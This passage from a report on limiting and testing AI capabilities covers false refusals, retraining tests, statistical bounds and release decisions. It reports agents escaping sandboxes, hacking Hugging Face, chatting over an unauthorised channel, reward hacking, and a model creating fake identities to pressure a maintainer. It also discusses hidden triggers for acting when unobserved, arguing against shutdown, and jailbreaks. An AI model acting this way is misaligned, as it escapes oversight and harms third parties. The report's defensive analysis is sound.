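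Both weaknesses make sense if the network has mainly learned to recognise the authorised domain and give bad answers elsewhere. That would serve the coding company poorly, because a customer's unusual but legitimate program might look like the wrong domain, and an attacker could present an exploit as a repair.

### False refusals and missed requests

Every method that refuses requests makes two kinds of mistake, and their numbers depend on the traffic as well as on the error rates. Most users of a coding assistant ask about code, so even a low rate of false refusals affects many people. If a fraction $p$ of requests is out of scope, and the assistant refuses a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of legitimate requests, then the share of refusals that are mistakes is

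$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+rp}.$$

The table below shows a hypothetical case with 100,000 requests a day, of which 2,000 are out of scope. It uses the rates for unfamiliar requests from Yunis and colleagues' maths and function experiment.

| Method | Legitimate requests refused per day | Out-of-scope requests answered per day | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 0 | 960 | About 0% |
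| Preference training | 980 | 440 | 39% |
| Probe | 3,920 | 140 | 68% |
| Circuit breakers | 15,680 | 80 | 89% |

The zero for fine-tuning comes from a rounded rate. A true rate of 0.4% would round to zero but mean 392 false refusals a day.

Switching from preference training to the probe would stop another 300 out-of-scope requests but add 2,940 false refusals, or about ten for each extra request stopped. Switching from the probe to circuit breakers would add 196 false refusals for each extra request stopped. On a public chatbot where a fifth of the requests were out of scope, a much smaller share of the probe's refusals, 15%, would be mistakes.

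Whether ten false refusals are acceptable depends on what the assistant would otherwise answer. Answering recipe requests takes only a little computation, so the company could accept a lenient method that misses some of them. A working program for stealing passwords could do serious harm, which justifies a stricter check aimed only at such requests.

The average rate also doesn't show which users get refused. Most false refusals will probably be of legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for an input that crashes the user's own program. If security repairs make up a tenth of the legitimate traffic and account for all of the probe's false refusals, an overall false refusal rate of 4% would mean that the assistant refuses 40% of legitimate security repairs. The company should therefore measure false refusals separately on security repairs before it chooses a threshold.

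## Testing whether the limits hold

Refusal rates show how an assistant answers the requests in a test. They don't show whether the refused ability is still in the weights, or whether fine-tuning has changed how the assistant behaves on subjects nobody thought to test. The coding company needs a separate test for each question, and needs to know how much evidence a clean result provides.

### Retraining to check that a capability is absent

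To test whether a model lacks a capability, a developer tries to restore it with a fixed amount of training, then gives the same training to a model that never had it. Deeb and Roger explain that the second model is needed because training can either uncover a hidden skill or teach a new one. If exploit skill appears after 200 training steps, the developer can't tell from the number of steps which of these happened.

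Roland and colleagues tested their dual-use subjects as follows:

1. Take 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the restricted subject. This is about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the text on that subject in the full training data of their 800-million-weight model.
2. Fine-tune a copy of each model on these passages for up to 200 passes, at a quarter of the highest learning rate from pretraining.
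3. Measure the loss on held-out text along the way, and keep the best result.
4. Compare the result with that of a model trained on filtered data.

Keeping the best result favours the attacker, as a safety test should. In the children's stories experiment, retraining also revealed a weakness in the unlearned model that was barely visible in its earlier scores.

Models should also have the same score before retraining, because a gain from 20% to 37% is hard to compare with one from 26% to 32%. Xiao and colleagues had this problem when they tested the effect of adding MCU to another unlearning method, so they saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data and compared pairs with nearly identical accuracy before retraining. The versions with MCU still recovered less accuracy.

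The result also depends on how much retraining the tester does. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model retrained on two of five removed topics and tested on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 200 steps would have reported 5% instead of 15%. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues used. This resistance may not carry over to other kinds of model. In October 2026, UK AISI found filtering effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

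The quality of the retraining examples also matters. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often fully restored an ability without the password, and sometimes restored abilities locked with other passwords too. But they warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who write them. For exploits, the company could supplement the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether an exploit works.

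Training the comparison model is the expensive part of the test. Deeb and Roger avoid it by retraining on some removed facts and testing others, but that doesn't work for a skill. Privacy researchers face the same expense when they check whether a model has forgotten someone's data, because they usually compare it with a model retrained without that data. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test that needs no retrained model, but it detects traces of particular data, not what a model can do. The coding company could instead train pairs of small models, one with exploit data and one without, and check whether the gap between them holds as model size increases.

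### Finding a disposition that prompts don't reveal

Ordinary retraining is less useful for detecting dispositions, because nearly any model can quickly learn to flatter a user or leave out a warning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the task harder by updating only a small random share of the weights. A model that already has the disposition should still learn to show it openly, while other models should struggle.

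They built five pairs of models with 8 billion weights. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers, and the other behaved well regardless. The hidden behaviours included flattery, omitting risks and arguing against being shut down. Ten standard attacks, each using 100 answers per model, could not distinguish the two models in a pair. They then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of its pair's hidden behaviour, without the trigger, updating 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly afterwards.

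To compare behaviours that differ in difficulty, they divide the score from limited training by the score from full training:

$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})},$$

where $e$ measures how strongly model $M$ shows the behaviour after $t$ steps, and $p$ is the share of weights that training may change. For larger models, $p$ is a share of the adapter's weights. In an open model with 35 billion weights, $R$ at 5% was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, but 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. This matched an earlier large search, which had found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the other two.

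A negative result is less informative, because none of the five models learned laziness well under the 5% limit, including the one that was already lazy. The tester also has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it, although related examples were enough to distinguish seven models built by another team from the model they came from. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so it's best used alongside ordinary tests for now.

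### Measuring how far a trait spreads

A developer also needs to know what a particular training set will do to a model. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* proposes "generalization propensity evaluations", which pair a narrow training signal with a test of a broader trait. The experiments on emergent misalignment have this form, with insecure code as the signal and harmful answers on other subjects as the trait. The paper recommends collecting many such pairs to build a profile of what a model tends to learn when several behaviours fit its training data.

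For the coding company, the signal could be the debugging conversations in which the engineer always agrees with the user. The trait test would present false claims about software, arithmetic, medicine and law, and measure how often the assistant confirms them. The company would compare three models: the original, one fine-tuned on the debugging data, and a control fine-tuned on the same prompts with replies that correct users when they are wrong. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of the agreeable replies from the effects of fine-tuning in general. The company should score flattery, deception and other behaviours separately, since a combined score can hide a change in one of them.

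The control also helps check the judge, which is usually another language model. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers will produce about 15 false alarms in 3,000 answers, even if all of them are harmless. A second judge from a different model family can catch some errors, but both judges may miss the same problems, so people should read a sample of the answers that both passed.

The company should repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, because some models became misaligned with one seed but not another. It should also vary the format, the system prompt and the kind of task, since a trait that seems absent may return when triggered. Tests for agents must also look realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test records that no tested model could reliably distinguish from real use. The scenarios varied in the type of activity, the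 model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement, but the paper still lists limited coverage and models' awareness of being tested as weaknesses.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the assistant violates its limits with probability $p$ on each request, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

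$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Independent trials, all clean | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If 3,000 trials produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is still 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in a million requests. A single violation in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the company then trains the assistant on that failure, it needs new test prompts, because passing the old ones may only show that the assistant learned those cases.

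Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 3,000 episodes would have had a 47% chance of including none of these cases. They were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working intended solution, so a sample of those tasks would have been much more likely to find them.

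The trials also have to be independent. If the company asks 30 questions 100 times each, it gets 3,000 answers but tests only 30 different situations. If each question either always or never causes a violation, 30 questions with no violations would give a bound of 9.5%, not 0.1%. The correct bound is usually between the two, but a test with no violations can't show where.

The same formula applies to random seeds. If three fine-tuning runs all turn out well, as many as 63% of future runs could still go wrong. Ten good runs reduce that bound to 26%. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the bound from 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

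The most serious limitation is that the bound covers only the kind of input tested. If a fraction $u$ of real requests belongs to a kind missing from the test, the overall rate could be as high as

$$(1-u)\,p_{\text{test}}+u.$$

With $p_{\text{test}}=0.1\%$ and $u=1\%$, that is about 1.1%, or 11,000 violations in a million requests. The company would learn more from a few hundred trials on the missing kind of input than from another million on familiar inputs, which would hardly improve this figure.

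### Longer tasks at OpenAI

Several incidents in 2026 happened under conditions that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post a result only on an internal channel, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions and posted the result outside the company.

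The length of the task was part of the problem. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. Even without such a decline, a constant 0.1% chance of a violation per hour would add up to about a 2.4% chance of at least one violation in a day. Testing a model on one-hour tasks would therefore understate the risk of a day-long task, and by more if the hourly rate rises during the task.

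OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It restored limited access with closer monitoring and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Tests can therefore predict real behaviour better when they resemble real use in content and length, although OpenAI needed the failures to build these ones.

### One boundary kept and others crossed

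In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could write exploits, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people (social engineering). They still crossed other boundaries, against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. A test for manipulation alone would have been reassuring but would have missed these violations.

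Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI reported in August that some training tasks could not be completed as intended, and that agents sometimes earned rewards by using methods that were not permitted. This became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The exploit test was similar in that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. The coding company should therefore test its assistant on bugs it cannot repair with the permitted tools, and check whether it stops and reports the problem.

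The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. So the rate in a research environment may greatly overstate the risk in a product, and a test of the product would greatly understate the risk of using the same model in research.

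Some failures are hard to anticipate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six further cases in September. In one, an agent needed an online source to cite for an answer it had computed, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user.

### Models that discounted signs of the real world

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during tests. The prompts told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and in July it reported three such incidents, involving six runs. This is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had an 88% chance of containing none of the six. The company later found a fourth incident in runs that its first search had missed.

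In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concludes that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Within the original task, somewhat clearer evidence hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

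Anthropic found no single cause. It suggests that models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That would be ordinary generalisation, in which a conclusion that was correct in training carries over to conditions where it is false. Not all the incidents fit this pattern, though. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

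Pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Behaviour that was very rare across all runs was therefore common in this kind of situation. These percentages don't directly predict rates in real use, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly this time.

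A difference too small to stand out from the noise in a test can still be real, so a developer should decide beforehand how large a decline would matter and run enough trials to detect it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included a few tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a checkpoint trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

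In a separate incident, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. In one run, the model targeted a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, crossing the boundary that OpenAI's agents had kept. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when researchers replayed the run from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A developer can't assume that a new model will keep the same boundaries as the last one, even in the same situation.

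### Testing without a theory of generalisation

If a test shows only how a model behaves on the kinds of input it contains, developers need some other reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere. A theory of generalisation could provide one by letting them use the training data and method to predict how a model will act on new kinds of input. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization" and thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

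Pachocki sees weaknesses in two current ways of getting models to behave well. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Relying on good behaviour learned from pretraining data is also fragile, because heavy training on hard goals can teach a model to bend its principles to fit the goal. Since no theory shows when either method will fail, he considers the ability to check the results arguably more important than the methods themselves. He also acknowledges that OpenAI's main way of checking, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He concludes that developers should scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows.

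*You Are What You Eat* argues, by contrast, that developers who try to align models through data need a deep understanding of how the data lead to behaviour, and that a shallow, empirical one would not be safe for a technology this powerful. It considers the objection that a theory this deep may be out of reach, and replies that the difficulty doesn't make the project less necessary.

The two positions are compatible, because Pachocki is talking about what developers can have soon and *You Are What You Eat* is about what they need. The statistics support the second point, since no number of clean trials on one kind of input can put an upper limit on the violation rate for another kind without an assumption that connects the two. The incidents show that such assumptions can fail. But a theory would need testing too, especially on models more capable than those used to develop it.

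Research between these positions may be more useful in the near term. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* aims for an empirical science of what causes models to generalise one way rather than another. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a formal framework for distinguishing fine-tuning that brings out a latent ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, a distinction that every retraining test depends on. Partial theories can also help testers decide what to check. Given the theorem on subliminal learning, for instance, the coding company has reason to check whether the model that wrote its training data started from the same weights as its assistant.

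## Combining the limits and deciding on release

By this stage the coding company has several imperfect limits. It may have filtered the training data, trained the assistant to refuse some requests and restricted its tools. It now has to decide whether these limits are good enough together, and who should be allowed to use the model.

### Bostrom's capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early framework in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was writing about a future system far more intelligent than people, and he distinguished limiting what such a system can do (capability control) from shaping what it wants (motivation selection, now usually part of alignment). His forms of capability control include:

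- **Boxing:** confining the system to an isolated environment with few channels to the outside.
- **Stunting:** limiting the system's computing power or the information it receives.
- **Tripwires:** running automatic checks for dangerous activity and shutting the system down if one of them finds any.

Sandboxes, data filtering and automated monitors are present-day versions of capability control, which Bostrom considered a temporary supplement to motivation selection. A boxed system can still influence the people who read its answers, and it may find flaws in the box that its builders missed. Stunting a system heavily may make it useless, but if it is stunted only lightly, it may work out what its builders withheld. He argued that people will eventually have to rely on the system's motives unless they intend to keep it locked up for ever. The worry about boxes now applies to real systems,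 since OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026.

### Limits on data, learning and the deployed system

Siddiqui and colleagues use the term capability control more broadly, to include stopping people from misusing a model. They divide the available limits into three layers and recommend using all three, a strategy called defence in depth.

| Layer | Example for the coding assistant | Main weakness |
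|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering exploits out of pretraining | The filter has to find nearly all the relevant text |
| Learning | Unlearning, or training the model to refuse | Fine-tuning can reverse it |
| Deployed system | Classifiers on requests and answers, limits on tools | Anyone who runs the weights can remove it |

Most of these limits work only with some probability, but information-flow control, a kind of system limit, can give a guarantee. It labels each piece of text the model receives and passes the label on to whatever the model derives from that text. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's web page containing a hidden instruction to delete a customer's database. Any resulting command inherits the page's "untrusted" label, and a fixed rule blocks deletion commands with that label, regardless of the model's reasoning. The guarantee depends on correct labels, though, and tracing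 which inputs influenced an answer can take more computation than generating the answer.

No layer yet solves the problem of dual-use knowledge or of models recombining harmless skills in harmful ways. Limits on the deployed system help most with recombined skills, because a filter can examine the finished answer regardless of how the model produced it.

Critics object that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove a dangerous part cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making a capability harder to restore still stops most attackers, who have limited resources. This reply is convincing for a model on a company's own servers but weaker for open weights, because one well-funded attacker can restore the capability and publish the result for everyone else.

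### Separate from alignment, or part of it?

Developers usually pursue capability control as part of alignment. Siddiqui and colleagues want to separate the two because alignment depends on context. An aligned model should explain some things to a student that it would refuse to tell a criminal, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. They think a few capabilities, such as detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, should be unavailable in any context. They also conjecture that most of the performance loss from safety training comes from restricting capabilities rather than from alignment.

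The opposite view, that a fully aligned model needs no separate limits, assumes perfect alignment, which no finite number of clean tests can establish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* accepts that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but says it is not necessary, because safety measures might also control an unaligned system. Whether any measures could control a highly capable unaligned system is disputed.

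A stronger reason to treat the goals together is that containment works better on a model that doesn't attempt to escape. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox across more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is also the most capable of the three at cybersecurity, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the drop. However, compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

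The coding company should therefore test the assistant's dispositions and its sandbox separately but plan for them together, since each improvement in the dispositions reduces how often the sandbox has to stop the assistant.

### The arithmetic of layers

If two limits each miss 5% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 0.25% get past both. That is correct only if the limits fail independently. In general,

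$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed}).$$

Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 pass the first limit. If the second limit catches 95% of those, 25 get through. If it catches only half, 250 get through, which is ten times as many and 2.5% of the total.

| Limits | Attacks that succeed | Chance of at least one success in ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|
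| One limit, missing 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Two limits, independent | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Two limits, half of the first one's misses also pass the second | 2.5% | 22% |

Repeated attempts matter because attackers rarely give up after one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success.

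Limits tend to fail together when they have the same weakness. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably both miss a request for an exploit that is phrased as a request for a repair, and the same fine-tuning can undo both unlearning and refusal training. A second text classifier may therefore add less protection than a restriction on tools, which doesn't depend on how the user words the request.

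To measure the overlap, the company should collect attacks that passed the first limit and run them against the second. By the three-over-$n$ rule, the second limit would have to block about 60 such attacks without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of attacks that pass the first. If the first limit misses 5% of attacks, the company would need to try about 1,200 to collect those 60.

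Extra layers also add false refusals. Two filters that each block 1% of legitimate requests will together block between 1% and 2%. Overlap helps here because a request that both filters wrongly block counts only once.

### Mythos Preview: access for selected partners

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unexpectedly good at exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws before similar models became widespread. At the time, Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

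By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is good evidence that a restricted release can help defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, which also had to meet security requirements, but most defenders were still excluded. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks argues in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

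The restriction was also meant to give Anthropic time to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing models of this class more widely.

### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

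Classifiers check requests to Fable and its answers. When they detect a risky subject, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. This fallback makes false alarms less harmful, because a legitimate user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic could therefore block more borderline requests, provided the older model was safe enough to answer them.

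Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. A universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, but more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch found none.

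Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argues that the severity of a jailbreak depends on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in arguing this, but comparison with weaker models is the right test of whether a jailbreak adds any danger.

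The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also causes more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic has since loosened other safeguards. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

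The current versions, released in November, keep the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm this by itself, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests. Checking the claim requires a separate measurement of how many known attacks the safeguards block.

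Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2 during training by holding back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic says the model performs about as well on these skills as the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and that related abilities such as coding are unaffected. The limit also applies to Mythos users because both versions have the same weights.

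### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its classifiers, access rules and monitoring each count as missing 100% of attacks when the layers' miss rates are combined, so the only remaining protection is the limits inside the weights. Because fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, both Bengio, Clare and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues consider filtering the pretraining data more robust than unlearning for such models. Considerable skill can remain if the developer filters only later stages of training, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

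| | Selected partners | One model, two sets of safeguards | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mythos Preview | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Who can try to reach the risky skill | Approved organisations | Everyone, though only approved users get lighter safeguards | Everyone, without outside limits |
| Limits that work after release | Access and monitoring | Classifiers, access and monitoring | Only those in the weights |
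| What the developer can do about a new attack | Withdraw access | Update the classifiers or withdraw access | Nothing to copies already downloaded |

The last row matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report within weeks because Fable 5 ran on servers it could update. A company that published a model's weights would have to anticipate such a technique before release.

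Open weights also have benefits for research, customisation and outside scrutiny. The coding company could publish an assistant's weights if it were willing for everyone to have the skills that remain after hostile fine-tuning. It can't justify publication with the refusal rate of its hosted product.

### Access control by user

Classifiers assess a request without information about who sent it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to make a virus evade immunity. Users can lie about their purpose in the conversation, but a verified identity or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake.

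Wybitul proposes the following procedure:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. The developer decides what proof each category requires, such as an identity check for moderate risks and a professional certificate for high ones.
3. A classifier assigns each answer to a category while the model generates it.
4. The system checks the user's credentials, then shows the answer, asks for verification or refuses. In uncertain cases it can answer but keep more detailed logs.

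This also makes it harder to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because those questions may now require verification. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, and that identity checks cost under $2 per user. No experiment has tested the proposal itself. One version would store each category's knowledge in a separate module, as GRAM does, and check credentials whenever a module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it.

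Access control is in tension with the absolute limits that Siddiqui and colleagues want, but the two can cover different capabilities. The coding company could apply an absolute limit to making pathogens more lethal, which nobody needs a commercial assistant to do, and access control to writing exploits, which security teams need to test their own systems.

Identity checks are not always feasible. The June export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even a correct check doesn't establish what someone intends to do, and an approved employee may share a login, change jobs or have an account stolen. Certificates that exist only in some countries exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere, and linking real names to requests creates a record that could leak or be used for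 surveillance.

Access tiers also change how the limits combine, because users who pass one limit no longer face another. If 5% of malicious applicants pass the vetting and then face no classifier, 5% reach the capability, however good the public classifier is. The developer therefore needs some limits that still apply to approved users, such as monitoring. Anthropic's safeguards look for patterns of misuse across several requests, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* sets 30 days of data retention as the default for this purpose. For business customers, the company is developing monitoring that keeps the stored data in the customer's own systems.

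A developer can also give customers a model's results without giving them unrestricted use of the model. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, even if they haven't joined the verification programme for security professionals. The coding company might meet most needs with a product that accepts a customer's code and returns only repairs, without making a special version for each customer. In October, Anthropic also divided its verification programme into three tiers, so that teams can apply for the access their work requires.

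### How rules treat scope

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets different rules for applications and general-purpose models. Many duties for an AI system depend on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If another company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties.

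A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Act defines it by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. So even if the coding company described its assistant as a repair tool, a general-purpose model underneath it would still be subject to duties that depend on what the model can do.

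Developers' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws, among other criteria. It then needs sufficient safeguards before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such policies by November 2025. They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. This is the right burden of proof, because a developer who waited for proof of danger might not have it until an attack happened.

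The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 set research priorities rather than binding rules. They recommend shared filters for weapons-related training data and unlearning that resists retraining, to keep hazardous capabilities out of models. They also want developers to fine-tune open-weight models for harm before release, to see what an attacker could achieve. These priorities fit the evidence on open weights well, but each developer still has to decide how much remaining hazardous capability is acceptable.

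### A release checklist

The company should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. If it can't answer a question, it should choose a narrower release, for example by withholding a tool or limiting access to approved users. Anyone considering an open-weight release should answer the questions for the weights alone, without counting classifiers or monitoring.

| Question | Evidence the answer needs |
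|---|---|
| What is in scope, and under which conditions? | A list of tasks with a status for each, naming the users, tools and number of attempts it covers |
| Did the model turn out as forecast? | A range written down before training, next to the measured scores |
| Are the capabilities marked "absent" really absent? | A retraining test with a stated amount of data, compared with a model that never had the capability |
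| Did fine-tuning change behaviour on other subjects? | A comparison with a control trained on good answers, over several random seeds and in the format of the training data |
| Do refusals hold without blocking proper work? | Miss rates on unfamiliar attacks, and false refusals counted separately for security repairs |
| Do the limits fail together? | Results for the second limit on attacks that passed the first, including repeated attempts |
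| Does the model respect boundaries when it can't finish a task? | Long, realistic tasks that have no permitted solution |
| Does the vetting keep the wrong people out? | Attempts to gain access with false or borrowed credentials, and a check that monitoring continues after approval |
| Which laws and thresholds apply? | The stated purpose, the amount of training computation, and test results compared with each threshold |
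| Can the company reverse the release? | A rehearsal of updating a classifier and withdrawing access, with the time each took |
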